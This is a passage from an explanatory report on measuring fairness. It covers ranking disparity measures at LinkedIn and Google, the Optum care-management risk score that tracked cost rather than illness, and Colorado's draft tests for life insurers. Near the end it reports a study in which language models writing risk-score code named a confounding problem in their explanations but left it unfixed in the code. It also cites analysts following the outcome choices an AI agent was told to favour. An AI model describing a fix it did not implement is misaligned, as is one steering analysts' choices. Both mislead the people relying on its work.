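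The penalty compares predicted probabilities of default, not ranks, which can make a serious disparity look small when defaults are rare. If every applicant's predicted risk lies between 1% and 9%, the distance can't exceed 0.08, even if all the young applicants have higher predicted risks than all the older ones and a lender could reject the whole group with one cut-off. One of the eight data sets, from the UK, has a default rate of only 4%, and its gaps were among the smaller ones in the study. For a lender that accepts and rejects people by rank, the rank-based gap would be the safer check on such a model. If the predicted risk sets the interest rate, the small distance may be accurate, because the applicants' rates would differ little.

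## Ranked lists at LinkedIn and Google: pair comparisons and exposure

A recruiter who searches LinkedIn for candidates gets a list sorted by score. Only the order matters, so a candidate can drop a place because somebody else's score went up. Researchers have adapted the yes/no measures to such lists mainly by comparing people in pairs and counting how often each group wins, by counting each group's share of the top places, or by adding up the attention each group gets from its places. A team at Google applied pair comparisons to a large recommender system, and LinkedIn re-ranked its search results by shares of the top places. Throughout, higher scores are better and place 1 is the top.

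### What a place in the list is worth

Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) point out in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* that recruiters usually start at the top of a list, tend to trust its order, and may never open the later pages. Any measure of disparity in a ranking therefore depends on an assumption about how quickly the value of a position falls further down the list.

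The example of eight people, with scores of 10, 20, 80 and 90 in group A and 40, 45, 55 and 60 in group B, shows how much the assumption matters. Ranked by score, group A holds places 1, 2, 7 and 8, and group B holds places 3 to 6.

| Assumed value of a place | Average for A | Average for B | Measure that implies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls in equal steps: 8, 7, 6 and so on down to 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | Pair comparisons |
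| 1 for the top two places, 0 for the rest | 0.5 | 0 | Share of the top two |
| Falls steeply, then levels off: 1, 0.63, 0.5 and so on down to 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.42 | Exposure |

The same list shows perfect parity, the total exclusion of B, or a 36% advantage for A.

### Pair comparisons

*Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression* (Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues, 2019) defines pairwise statistical parity by comparing one person drawn at random from each group. Parity holds when both are equally likely to rank higher. If there are no ties, each group's member ranks higher in half of the pairs.

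In the eight-person list, each group wins 8 of the 16 pairs, which is why the AUC between them was 0.5. The list therefore satisfies pairwise parity exactly, even though A holds the top two and bottom two places.

Swapping neighbours from different groups counts the same anywhere in the list, because it reverses the order of one pair whether they are at places 2 and 3 or at places 6 and 7. Pairwise parity between two groups is therefore equivalent to the groups having the same average place.

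Pairwise parity is a weaker form of demographic parity, and it also ignores merit. Narasimhan and colleagues note that identical score distributions guarantee it, but in the example of the eight people it holds even though the distributions differ. Narasimhan and colleagues recommend it mainly where the groups are too different for anyone to say which of two items deserves the higher place.

Where somebody can say, the auditor can keep only the pairs in which one person has the better outcome:

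accuracy(A over B) = probability that a member of A outranks a member of B, given that the member of A has the better outcome

Pairwise equal opportunity, which extends equal opportunity to pairs, requires accuracy(A over B) to equal accuracy(B over A). For yes/no outcomes, these two accuracies are Kallus and Zhou's xAUCs. Each misordered pair ranks the more deserving person too low and the other too high. Narasimhan and colleagues therefore treat equal opportunity and equalised odds as equivalent when all pair accuracies must be equal.

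Pair comparisons also work for outcomes that are amounts, such as insurance claims, where separation is hard to apply. Of any two drivers with claims, one has nearly always claimed more, and an auditor can check whether the model ranked that driver higher. But a pair whose claims differ by $10 counts as much as a pair whose claims differ by $10,000.

### Google's experiment with preferred pairs

A recommender system picks items such as articles or products for each user. In *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019) worried that a Google recommender system was ranking a sensitive group of items too low. The group made up about 0.2% of all items, and the paper does not name it or the product.

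Their measure, pairwise accuracy, is the probability that an item the user clicks ranks above a relevant item the user doesn't click. Promoting clickbait could raise this figure, so they compare only clicked items that held the user's interest equally afterwards, measured for example by time spent reading.

They also split the pairs by group, because the overall figure can hide a serious problem. They give an example with three items from each group:

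| Order shown | Clicked item | Accuracy, all pairs | Within its group | Against the other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2, A3, B1, A1, B2, B3 | A1 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| A1, A2, A3, B1, B2, B3 | B1 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 3 |

The clicked item is fourth in both lists, but in the second list every item from A ranks above every item from B, even when the user wants one from B.

Ordinary click records can't supply the data. Users click high places more often whatever stands there, so the records partly reflect the old ranking. Beutel and colleagues therefore ran an experiment on a small percentage of live requests:

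1. They drew two items at random from those the system considered relevant.
2. They showed them in places 2 and 3, in random order.
3. If the user clicked one of the two, they recorded which one and how much the user engaged with it.

They used half of these pairs to train a new version of the ranking model and the other half to test it. The training added a penalty that grew when the model was better at predicting clicks on one group's items than on the other's. It used only pairs with one item from each group. The results show how much higher pairwise accuracy was for other items than for the sensitive group:

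| Pairs compared | Original model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8.3% | 2.5% |
| Within a group | 14.9% | 16.7% |
| Between groups | 35.6% | 2.6% |

These figures are ratios because Beutel and colleagues did not disclose the accuracies. For example, if the original model had ranked the clicked item first in 60% of between-group pairs where that item came from the sensitive group, it would have done so in 81% of those where the clicked item came from outside the group. The within-group gap is less worrying than it looks, because items in the small group resemble one another and are therefore harder to rank. The gap disappeared when the researchers excluded very similar pairs.

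The improvement made the model less accurate for the other items. Users clicked the sensitive items less often than the others in most of these pairs. The original model ranked the sensitive items first about as often as users clicked them, and the new model ranked them first more often than that. Overall engagement stayed about the same in most live tests, but a change affecting 0.2% of items could hardly have changed it much.

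Calibration can conflict with fairness between pairs, just as it can with equal error rates. Beutel and colleagues prove that calibration doesn't guarantee pairwise fairness with the example of a model that gives every item its group's average click rate. The model is calibrated for both groups, but it ranks every item from the more popular group above every item from the other. When it compares two items from different groups, it is therefore right only if the user prefers the one from the more popular group.

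The experiment also covers only the last stage of the system. An earlier stage selects the relevant items from the whole collection, and an item it leaves out never enters a pair. Beutel and colleagues assume the earlier stage is fair and say it needs separate research.

### Age without age groups

Age and income have no natural groups, so an auditor who wants to compare two groups has to choose a dividing line. Suppose five applicants aged 29, 35, 31, 52 and 48 rank in that order, from first to last. If we pair each applicant below the line with each one above it, a line at 40 puts the younger applicant higher in all 6 pairs. With the line at 33, the younger applicant ranks higher in 5 of 6 pairs, and with the line at 50, in 3 of 4.

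Narasimhan and colleagues already had a version of equal opportunity that needs no line. It asks whether the model is equally accurate when the older and when the younger of two people should rank higher. In *Fair Bubble Sort* (Ferrara, Miyauchi and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo and its research units extend pairwise parity in the same way. Their measure, continuous pairwise parity, uses Kendall's tau, a standard correlation between two orders:

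τ = (pairs with the older person lower − pairs with the older person higher) ÷ all pairs

parity = 1 − |τ|

Among the five applicants, the older person ranks lower in 8 of the 10 pairs and higher in 2. That gives a τ of 0.6 and a parity of 0.4, where 1 is perfect parity. The measure uses only the order of the ages, and with two groups it equals 1 exactly when pairwise statistical parity holds.

The same paper gives a method for repairing a list by repeatedly swapping two neighbours when the younger is directly above the older. Each swap reverses one pair, which reduces the difference between the two counts by 2. The difference here is 6, so three swaps reach parity. One possible result is the order 35, 29, 52, 48, 31. Ferrara and colleagues prove that no other method reaches the target by reversing fewer pairs.

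Reversing a pair with nearly equal scores does less harm than reversing one with very different scores, but the proof doesn't cover penalties that depend on the score gap. In tests of every possible case with up to nine people and evenly spaced scores, the method's total penalty was at most 1.46 times the minimum. On four public data sets, the method also reached a given level of parity while changing the original order less than methods that first divide people into groups.

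The measure detects only a steady trend, as Ferrara and colleagues acknowledge. A list with middle-aged people at both ends and the youngest and oldest in the middle can score 1, much as the eight people do. The measure can also understate harm to a small group, which follows from their formula for two groups. If 5 people in a list of 100 hold the bottom five places, they lose all 475 of their pairs against the others. But there are 4,950 pairs in total, and pairs within a group count as neutral, so parity is still 0.90. With only two groups, an auditor learns more from the share of cross-group pairs that each group wins.

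### Shares of the top places at LinkedIn

LinkedIn's recruiter search first finds the people who match a recruiter's criteria and then ranks them. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, measured whether the top of the list had the same gender mix as all the people who matched. Their basic measure is skew:

skew at k = ln(group's share of the top k ÷ group's target share)

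A skew of zero means the group has its target share, and a negative skew means it has less. In an example from Geyik and colleagues, 32,000 men and 48,000 women match a search, so men's target is 40%. If only 20 of the top 100 are men, the ratio is 0.5 and the skew is −0.69. (They print −0.3, the base-10 logarithm.) Because skew is a logarithm, half the target and twice the target give skews of equal size and opposite sign. Skew is undefined if a group has nobody in the top k, as with group B in the top two of the eight.

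Skew can also be calculated as a group's selection rate divided by the overall selection rate. The top 100 contains 1 in 1,600 of the men and 1 in 800 of everyone, so the men's skew is again 0.5. Their impact ratio would be lower, at 0.375, because it compares them with the most favoured group, the women, of whom 1 in 600 appear. The four-fifths threshold is meant for the impact ratio, so it should not be applied to skew.

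The minimum skew is the skew of the worst-off group. Like a selection rate, it depends on the cut-off, which here is a number of places in the list. For the eight people, it is undefined at two places, −0.41 at three, zero at four and −0.41 again at six, where A has become the worse-off group.

To cover the whole list, Geyik and colleagues also used a divergence, NDKL:

NDKL = Σ d(i) ÷ log₂(i + 1), divided by Σ 1 ÷ log₂(i + 1)

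Here d(i) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of shares is from another, between the group shares in the top i places and the targets. The weights make early places count most. The overall measure does not show which group is behind, since swapping A and B throughout the list leaves it unchanged. It also cannot reach zero in a mixed pool, because the first place always belongs entirely to one group. The list of eight people scores 0.30, and even a list that alternates A and B scores 0.19. Short lists therefore look worse than long ones. The measure is still used, for example in *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026).

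LinkedIn's re-ranking method fills the list from the top:

1. For place k, multiply each group's target share by k. Rounded down, this is the group's minimum number of people in the top k; rounded up, it is the maximum.
2. If any group is about to miss its minimum, take the highest-scoring remaining person from such a group.
3. Otherwise, take the highest-scoring remaining person from any group that is below its maximum.

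With a target of 50% for each group, the eight people's scores appear in the order 90, 60, 80, 55, 45, 20, 40, 10. The top two, four and six now contain equal numbers from each group, but the person with 60 ranks above the one with 80, and the person with 20 ranks above the one with 40. Geyik and colleagues prove that the method always meets the minimums with up to three groups but can fail with four or more. They also offer a slower method that always meets them.

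LinkedIn tested the re-ranking for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of recruiters, showing re-ranked lists to a random half. The share of searches that met the minimum for both genders at every rank rose from 33% to 95%. The average minimum skew in the top 100 went from −0.259, where the worse-off gender has about 77% of its target, to −0.011, or 99%. The number of messages recruiters sent and the number candidates accepted each changed by less than 1%, and neither change was statistically significant. LinkedIn then extended the method to all users of the tool.

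The results show that the method worked as designed and that recruiters did not send fewer messages. The published figures don't break down messages by gender, so they don't establish whether women received more messages or jobs.

Geyik and colleagues describe their target as equal opportunity because they treat everyone who matches a search as qualified. The share of the top k takes merit into account only under that definition. They write that the same method would deliver demographic parity if the target were the mix among all candidates. A person who meets a recruiter's filters may still be unsuited to the job, so the measure is closer to a selection rate among people who passed a first screen.

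### LinkedIn after 2019

By 2023 LinkedIn had a different default. In *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn*, Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues (2023) say that a model which distributes scarce opportunities should give equally qualified people similar scores, a condition they formalize as sufficiency. They class the 2019 re-ranking as a product decision aimed at fairer results, and want such decisions to stay outside the model.

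The case study is "People Also Viewed", a list of profiles that LinkedIn suggests to members. Among men and women with similar scores, the women's profiles led to more new connections, so the model's scores for women were too low. LinkedIn tried to close the gap without using gender but eventually decided to use it.

Equalising outcome rates at each score can correct that kind of error, but it doesn't control who ends up at the top, as Beutel and colleagues' calibrated model shows. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues accept that their default may only preserve the status quo. A group that has rarely used the site has few successes in the data, so its members get low scores and few chances to show that those scores are wrong. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues suggest setting aside some sessions, perhaps 5%, to display people whose scores may be too low.

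Behzad and colleagues checked the recruiter search without LinkedIn's permission. Between December 2024 and May 2025 they bought access to a cheaper version of the tool, ran 78 searches from New York and collected about 26,000 ranked candidates. They inferred gender mainly from first names, and these inferences matched their own reading of 5,700 profiles in 95% of cases. In nearly every search where they could estimate the gender mix of the full list, women had a smaller share of the top 25 places than of the full list. The gap was close to zero by places 75 to 100.

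Part of that pattern may come from rounding. Suppose women are a fifth of the people who match a search. LinkedIn's published rule rounds a fifth of four down to zero, so men can take the first four places, leaving women 20 percentage points below their share. The rule lets women fall short by almost one person at any place in the list. That shortfall is 9 points at place 9, 3 points at place 24 and less than 1 point at place 99. Rounding can't explain a shortfall of several women in the first 25, though, and LinkedIn had reported skew near zero there too.

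The audit does not establish that the re-ranking failed, either. The cheaper tool hides candidates who are too distant from the account holder's network, and LinkedIn may have changed the system since describing it. Skew also magnifies small errors in the target share, so Behzad and colleagues calculated it only for the 12 searches in which less than 1% of candidates were hidden. It ranged from about −1.5 to 1.5 for women and from −0.4 to 0.4 for men. Some of that difference could be arithmetic, because gaining or losing the same number of places changes a smaller group's skew more. For example, if women are a fifth of the pool and hold 3 of the top 25 places instead of 5, their skew is −0.51 and the men's is 0.10. However, the researchers found no correlation between skew and a group's share of the pool.

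They also repeated many searches over five days and found that some groups' positions fluctuated more than others'. Skew for a single day's list doesn't capture this fluctuation, which matters because a candidate who appears near the top on Monday and is gone by Wednesday has less chance of getting a job than one who stays there all week.

Researchers have not agreed on a replacement. *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness* (2025) notes that fairness at the top of a list has no widely accepted definition. For hiring software, *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) combines several measures. One applies the four-fifths ratio to the number of applicants who stay in the top k after their demographic details are changed. Another compares error rates within the top k.

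### Exposure

Counting the top 25 treats places 1 and 25 as equal and place 26 as worthless. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, instead give each place a weight for the attention it attracts, ideally the share of users who look at it. In their examples they borrow the weights of a common measure of search quality:

exposure at place j = 1 ÷ log₂(1 + j)

They illustrate the problem with six applicants for a software job. Relevance is the share of employers who would find the applicant suitable.

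| Place | Applicant | Relevance | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Man | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 3 | Man | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Woman | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| 5 | Woman | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| 6 | Woman | 0.75 | 0.36 |

The women's average relevance is 0.76, 4% lower than the men's 0.79. Their average exposure is 0.39, 45% lower than the men's 0.71. (Singh and Joachims write 30%, roughly the difference between the two exposure averages.) Sorting alone produces this disparity, even if the model is perfectly accurate.

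They propose three possible conditions:

- **Equal exposure:** the groups have the same average exposure.
- **Exposure in proportion to merit:** average exposure divided by average relevance is the same in each group.
- **Clicks in proportion to merit:** the expected number of clicks, which is exposure times relevance, divided by average relevance is the same in each group.

A single fixed order can rarely meet any of these conditions, so Singh and Joachims show different orders to different users. For the six applicants, showing half of the employers the men first and the other half the women first would give both groups an average exposure of 0.55. Exposure would be proportional to merit if about 53% of employers saw the men first. Singh and Joachims use linear programming, a standard way to optimise under constraints, to find the mixture that least reduces the list's usefulness to users.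 In their calculation, equal exposure lowered its usefulness to employers by only 0.4%.

Ranking quality falls only slightly because the applicants are so alike. If the women's relevance were between 0.01 and 0.03, equal exposure would still require the same mixture, and employers would see many unsuitable applicants near the top. The other two conditions avoid this by taking relevance into account. But all three conditions hold only on average over many users, so an employer with one vacancy still sees a lopsided list.

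Exposure can differ even when the groups have equal shares of the top places. After LinkedIn's method re-ranks the eight people, the top two, four, six and eight places each contain equal numbers from both groups, but A's average exposure is still 22% higher because A has the first place.

### Which yes/no measures the conditions resemble

The opening example of the lender shows where each condition comes from. Acceptance counts as an exposure of 1 and rejection as 0, and people who would repay count as having merit. In group A, 60 of 100 people would repay and the lender accepts 60, while in group B, 40 of 100 would repay and it accepts 30.

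Equal exposure then means equal selection rates. Clicks in proportion to merit means that the share of repayers accepted, which is 48 of 60 in A and 24 of 40 in B, must be the same in both groups. That share is the true positive rate, so this condition is equal opportunity.

Exposure in proportion to merit does not derive from any single earlier measure. It divides the selection rate by the base rate, which gives 60/60 = 1 for A and 30/40 = 0.75 for B. This ratio equals the true positive rate divided by the positive predictive value (0.8/0.8 and 0.6/0.8), so a group can reach the required ratio in ways that don't help its deserving members. If the lender accepted ten more people from B who would default, B's ratio would rise to 1, but its repayers would be no better off. A platform could likewise meet the condition in a ranking by giving a group's exposure to its least relevant members. Checking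 whether clicks are in proportion to merit would reveal this.

### Doubts about the weights and about merit

The logarithmic weights are a convention. If attention falls as 1 ÷ j instead, so that second place gets half the attention of first place and third place gets a third, the women in the example have 66% less exposure than the men, rather than 45% less. If an employer reads all six applications carefully, the gap is zero. Studies disagree about the right attention curve, and *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) lists the curves that existing measures use. Published exposure gaps are comparable only if they use the same weights.

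Singh and Joachims reply that a platform can replace the convention with its own data by changing the order experimentally and seeing where users look. This is a good answer for the platform, but an outside auditor usually can't run the experiment. Measured weights can also be wrong. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) cites evidence that an item which stands out visually draws more attention than its place would predict. Its remedy is to show users fewer of the rankings whose exposure is uncertain. Beutel and colleagues' experiment largely avoids the problem because the two items appear in places 2 and 3 in random order.

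Merit is harder to measure than attention. Singh and Joachims assume that the true relevances are known, and they concede that the women's slightly lower figures could come from 3% of employers being biased against them. Giving exposure in proportion to those figures would pass the bias on, though less than sorting by them does. They reply that newer methods can estimate relevance from clicks while correcting for where the items were ranked. These methods account for what users didn't see, but a prejudiced employer who sees a woman's profile and ignores it still lowers her measured merit. Beutel and colleagues' preferred pairs have the same weakness, since clicks determine which item counts as preferred.

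*The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* (2023) calls it a "tenuous assumption" that relevance is a proxy for worthiness. It sets five criteria that a merit estimate should meet before it is used to distribute exposure: credibility, consistency, stability, comparability and availability. In tests on three data sets, relevance estimated from clicks did not always meet them. If no available estimate does, a platform can still require equal exposure or a share of the top k without judging who deserves what, although either rule can push strong candidates down the list.

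Group averages can also hide what happens to individuals. Under Singh and Joachims's solution for the six applicants, exposure still falls steeply from the first man to the third, although their relevance differs by only 0.02. *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* (2026) points out more generally that a comparison between groups cannot show how much of the total inequality lies within them. *What's in a Query* (2025) uses the worst individual case rather than a sum over individuals, because a sum can hide a few people who fare very badly.

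## A US health-care programme: a ranking that was calibrated to cost

Many American hospitals run care management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial risk scores to choose patients. High scores are favourable here because they lead to extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of these scores at a large academic hospital. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar medical costs, but the Black patients were considerably sicker.

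The score came from Impact Pro, made by Optum, part of the insurer UnitedHealth Group. It predicted a patient's total medical spending in the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for enrolment. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctor, who considered whether the programme would help them.

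The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients from 2013 to 2015. Most had more than one yearly score, so the analysis counts patient-years, 11,929 for Black patients and 88,080 for white patients.

### One score and two outcomes

Obermeyer and colleagues plotted calibration curves by race:

1. Rank all the patient-years by score and divide them into 100 percentiles.
2. In each percentile, calculate the average cost that Black patients and white patients went on to have, and plot the two averages against the percentile.
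3. Do the same for a measure of health, such as the number of active chronic conditions.

Where the two lines meet, Black and white patients with the same score have the same average outcome. The strict term for this is sufficiency rather than calibration.

| Outcome at the same score | Black patients | White patients | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, median score | $5,147 | $4,995 | 3% |
| Cost, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 | 4% |
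| Chronic conditions, 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 | 26% |

The cost lines nearly coincide, with Black patients costing slightly more than their scores predict, but the illness lines are far apart. Blood tests and other measurements confirmed that Black patients were sicker at the same score, with more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Using estimates from other research, Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the gap in diabetes severity alone implies a 30% difference in mortality.

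This kind of plot suits almost any score, and stretching the scale doesn't affect it because it uses ranks. An auditor can also see where on the scale the gap lies and read its size at the 55th and 97th percentiles, where the hospital acted on the score. The main drawback is that the plot needs a lot of data. Each percentile here contains about 1,000 patient-years, but on average only about 120 of them belong to Black patients, so the researchers also plotted averages for each tenth of the scale, with confidence intervals.

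### Why the curves disagree

Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Their average cost was still higher ($8,442 against $7,540) because they had more conditions (1.9 on average against 1.2). They had lower costs for specialists and planned surgery, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poor transport, inflexible jobs, distrust of doctors and discrimination by doctors.

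Suppose, as a simplification, that each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of spending a year for a white patient and $1,500 for a Black patient. A perfect cost predictor would give the same score, $6,000, to a white patient with three conditions and a Black patient with four. A perfect illness predictor would give the same score to all patients with four conditions, but the white patients would cost $8,000 and the Black patients $6,000. No score can pass both tests, except among patients with no illness, because Black and white patients with the same average illness have different average costs.

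An auditor who plotted only costs would therefore have cleared the score, and one who plotted only illness would have called it heavily biased. Both curves are correct. The choice between them can't be made from the data alone, because it depends on what the hospital wants the score to do.

### What selection rates would have shown

Black patients accounted for 11.9% of the patient-years in the sample and 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile. If 3% of all patient-years are above the cut-off, the selection rate is about 4.5% for Black patients and 2.8% for white patients. The impact ratio for white patients is 0.63, so the score would have looked biased against them under the four-fifths rule.

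Equalizing selection rates would have reduced the Black share of places from 17.7% to 11.9%, even though the Black patients near the cut-off were already sicker than the white ones. Coots, Linn and colleagues describe a similar problem in lung cancer screening in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (2024). In their data, 74% of Black people and 62% of white people have a risk above the recommended 2% threshold. To screen 62% of each group, doctors would have to raise the threshold for Black people to about 2.6%, and would then turn away some Black people who could expect to benefit.

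A selection-rate comparison couldn't have identified the cause either, because it uses only each person's group and the decision. A perfectly accurate score would produce rates of 4.5% and 2.8% if serious need were 1.6 times as common among Black patients, but a distorted score could produce the same rates if serious need were three times as common. Adding illness data would reveal the distortion but not explain it. Obermeyer and colleagues found the explanation by comparing the two curves and knowing that the developer had trained the score to predict cost.

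### Changing the predicted outcome

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on two-thirds of the hospital's data. All used the same method and none used race, but each predicted a different outcome: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays) or the number of active chronic conditions. The table shows what each model's top 3% of patients accounted for in the remaining third of the data.

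| Outcome predicted | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The Black share of the top group is nearly twice as high under the last model as under the first. Both models captured almost the same share of avoidable costs, so a developer who checked accuracy on that outcome would have had little reason to prefer either.

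Applying the four-fifths rule here would favour the wrong model. If Black patients made up 11.9% of the test data, the impact ratio for white patients would be 0.82 for the total cost model, which passes, and 0.37 for the chronic conditions model, which is far below the 0.8 threshold.

The study's best-known figure comes from a separate simulation. The researchers took a white patient above the 97th percentile and a Black patient below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally healthy, which raised the Black share above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which aren't known when a model makes its predictions, and it only replaced white patients with Black ones. The 46.5% therefore doesn't show what share an unbiased algorithm would select,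 although Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019) reported it that way. The 26.7% from the chronic conditions model is a better guide to what changing the target could achieve.

A hospital that has only cost data can still change the model's inputs. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a later guide by Obermeyer and others, advises against concentrating on inputs, warning that a model with a biased target will be biased "regardless of the input variables you include" (quoted in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment*, 2021). *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) finds, however, that leaving out some predictors can make the choice of patients both more accurate and more equitable, since additional inputs can help a model predict the wrong outcome more precisely. The paper compares simple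 and complex models trained to predict cost on a synthetic copy of the hospital's records, which Obermeyer and colleagues released.

### The doctors' decisions

The score alone didn't determine who joined the programme. Only 1.3% of patient-years ended in enrolment, and 19.2% of those belonged to Black patients. Drawing patients at random from each percentile, at the hospital's actual enrolment rate for that percentile, would have given a Black share of 18.3%. Obermeyer and colleagues credit doctors with correcting a small part of the bias, but the difference between 19.2% and 18.3% could easily be due to chance (p = 0.83). Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health in each percentile would have given a Black share of 26.9%.

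Rayid Ghani, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Nature that audits should compare algorithms with human decisions before concluding that an algorithm makes things worse. The study doesn't fully allow that comparison, because the doctors had the algorithm's help and their choices don't show whom they would have picked without it.

### Optum's response

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted Optum after finishing their analysis. The company repeated it on 3.7 million commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. Across the whole data set, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. This total isn't comparable with the gap of one condition per patient at the hospital's cut-off. The two teams then replaced the cost target with an index that combined cost and health, without changing the model's inputs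 or training method. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

Optum was less accommodating in public. According to Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, the company welcomed the finding that its model was "highly predictive of cost" but called the conclusions misleading, because hospitals should also rely on other data and doctors' judgement. In Massive Science's *Is artificial intelligence worsening COVID-19's toll on Black Americans?*, a spokesman later said the study had "grossly mischaracterized" a cost-prediction tool on the basis of one health system's incorrect use of it. Obermeyer agreed that the score predicted cost equally well for both races, but replied that everyone was using it to predict risk.

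Optum's defence is a good one for a hospital that wants to forecast its budget, but weaker for the use in the study. That use was not unusual. Obermeyer and colleagues note that developers across the industry predicted cost, and that the Society of Actuaries had judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted it. Some of the blame may still lie with the hospital. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* quotes an industry analyst, Cynthia Burghard, as saying that best practice was to choose patients using several kinds of information, not just cost.

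New York's insurance and health regulators did not accept the distinction between the tool and its use. In October 2019 they told UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it.

### Is illness the right outcome?

A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy. It gives mild and severe conditions the same weight and includes only those a doctor has diagnosed. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023), which reanalyses the study's data, calls this choice of outcome "itself imperfect" but keeps it to match the original comparison.

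Relying on diagnoses can hide a disparity. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model trained to predict whether a doctor has ever diagnosed a person with diabetes. When the researchers also counted people whose blood tests showed the disease, they found that the model underestimated risk in every group, especially among Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, even though it used race as an input. In the hospital's data, Black patients averaged 4.3 outpatient visits a year and white patients 4.9, so doctors may have missed more of Black patients' illnesses. If so, the true gap in health was larger than the curve shows. The blood tests in the hospital's data offer some protection against this error, but only patients who were tested have results.

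A more basic objection is that the programme may not help the sickest patients most. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals assume it does. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that ranking people by risk is not the best use of places if the benefit doesn't rise steadily with risk. A hospital could try to predict the benefit itself, but that is much harder because no patient's record shows the same year both with and without the programme. The paper adds that there can be strong moral reasons to put high-risk people first even when others would gain more. A calibration curve for illness tests whether equally needy patients get equal priority, but it can't show whether need is the right basis for priority.

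### Recent work on choosing the outcome

Auditors may be able to compare possible outcomes using a small data set. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) used a sample of 1,024 patients balanced by race, 3% of the available data. For each race, it measured how readily a model learns total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions. Among high-risk patients, the racial gap in this measure disappeared when the outcome was chronic conditions.

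Other researchers have studied outcomes that are missing for some patients. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats illness and cost as separate outcomes of the same decision and allows for unobserved outcomes. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), on predicting acute heart disease from electrocardiograms, warns that selective observation can make an outcome look more predictable than it is.

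Treatment can also distort the outcome. If a care programme works, the patients who joined it stay healthier, and a model trained on their records will predict low risk for people like them. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) explains the usual remedy, which is to train only on patients who did not receive the programme. This works if the recorded characteristics account for any link between joining and how patients would have fared without the programme, and if every kind of patient had some chance of not joining. Obermeyer and colleagues checked for this problem and ruled out a large effect on their health measures.

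Zhang and Coston tested whether language models would apply the remedy when asked to write code for a risk score. Without guidance, none of the six models they tested in August 2026 did so for health care, and five newer models did so in 2% of responses. In 40% of responses, the newer models mentioned the problem in the explanation but did not fix it in the code. When the prompt named the target, the assumption and the procedure, the code was correct at least 99% of the time. An analyst who leaves the choice to the model may not catch the mistake. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly instructed to favour.

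## Colorado's draft life insurance tests: approvals and premiums side by side

A life insurer decides whether to cover an applicant and what to charge. In September 2023, Colorado's insurance regulator drafted tests for racial gaps in both decisions, using nearly the same steps for each. The approval test is an ordinary yes/no test, and the premium test adapts it to a price. Approval is favourable to the applicant, while a high premium is unfavourable. The draft has not become a rule, but few official documents show so directly how to adapt a yes/no test to a price.

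Colorado's SB 21-169, a 2021 law, forbids insurers from using outside data or algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate. The law covers discrimination based on race, religion, sex, disability and several other characteristics, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulation on AI Testing for Life Insurers*. The Colorado Division of Insurance's draft regulation, *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*, covers only race and ethnicity. It applies to life insurers that use external data, such as credit scores, shopping habits, home ownership and education, or models built on such data.

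### The two tests

| | Approvals | Premiums |
|---|---|---|
| People tested | Applicants | Customers with a policy |
| Outcome | Approved or denied | Premium per $1,000 of cover |
| Method | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
| Groups | Hispanic, Black and Asian Pacific Islander, each against White | The same |
| First step | Is p below 0.05? | Is p below 0.05? |
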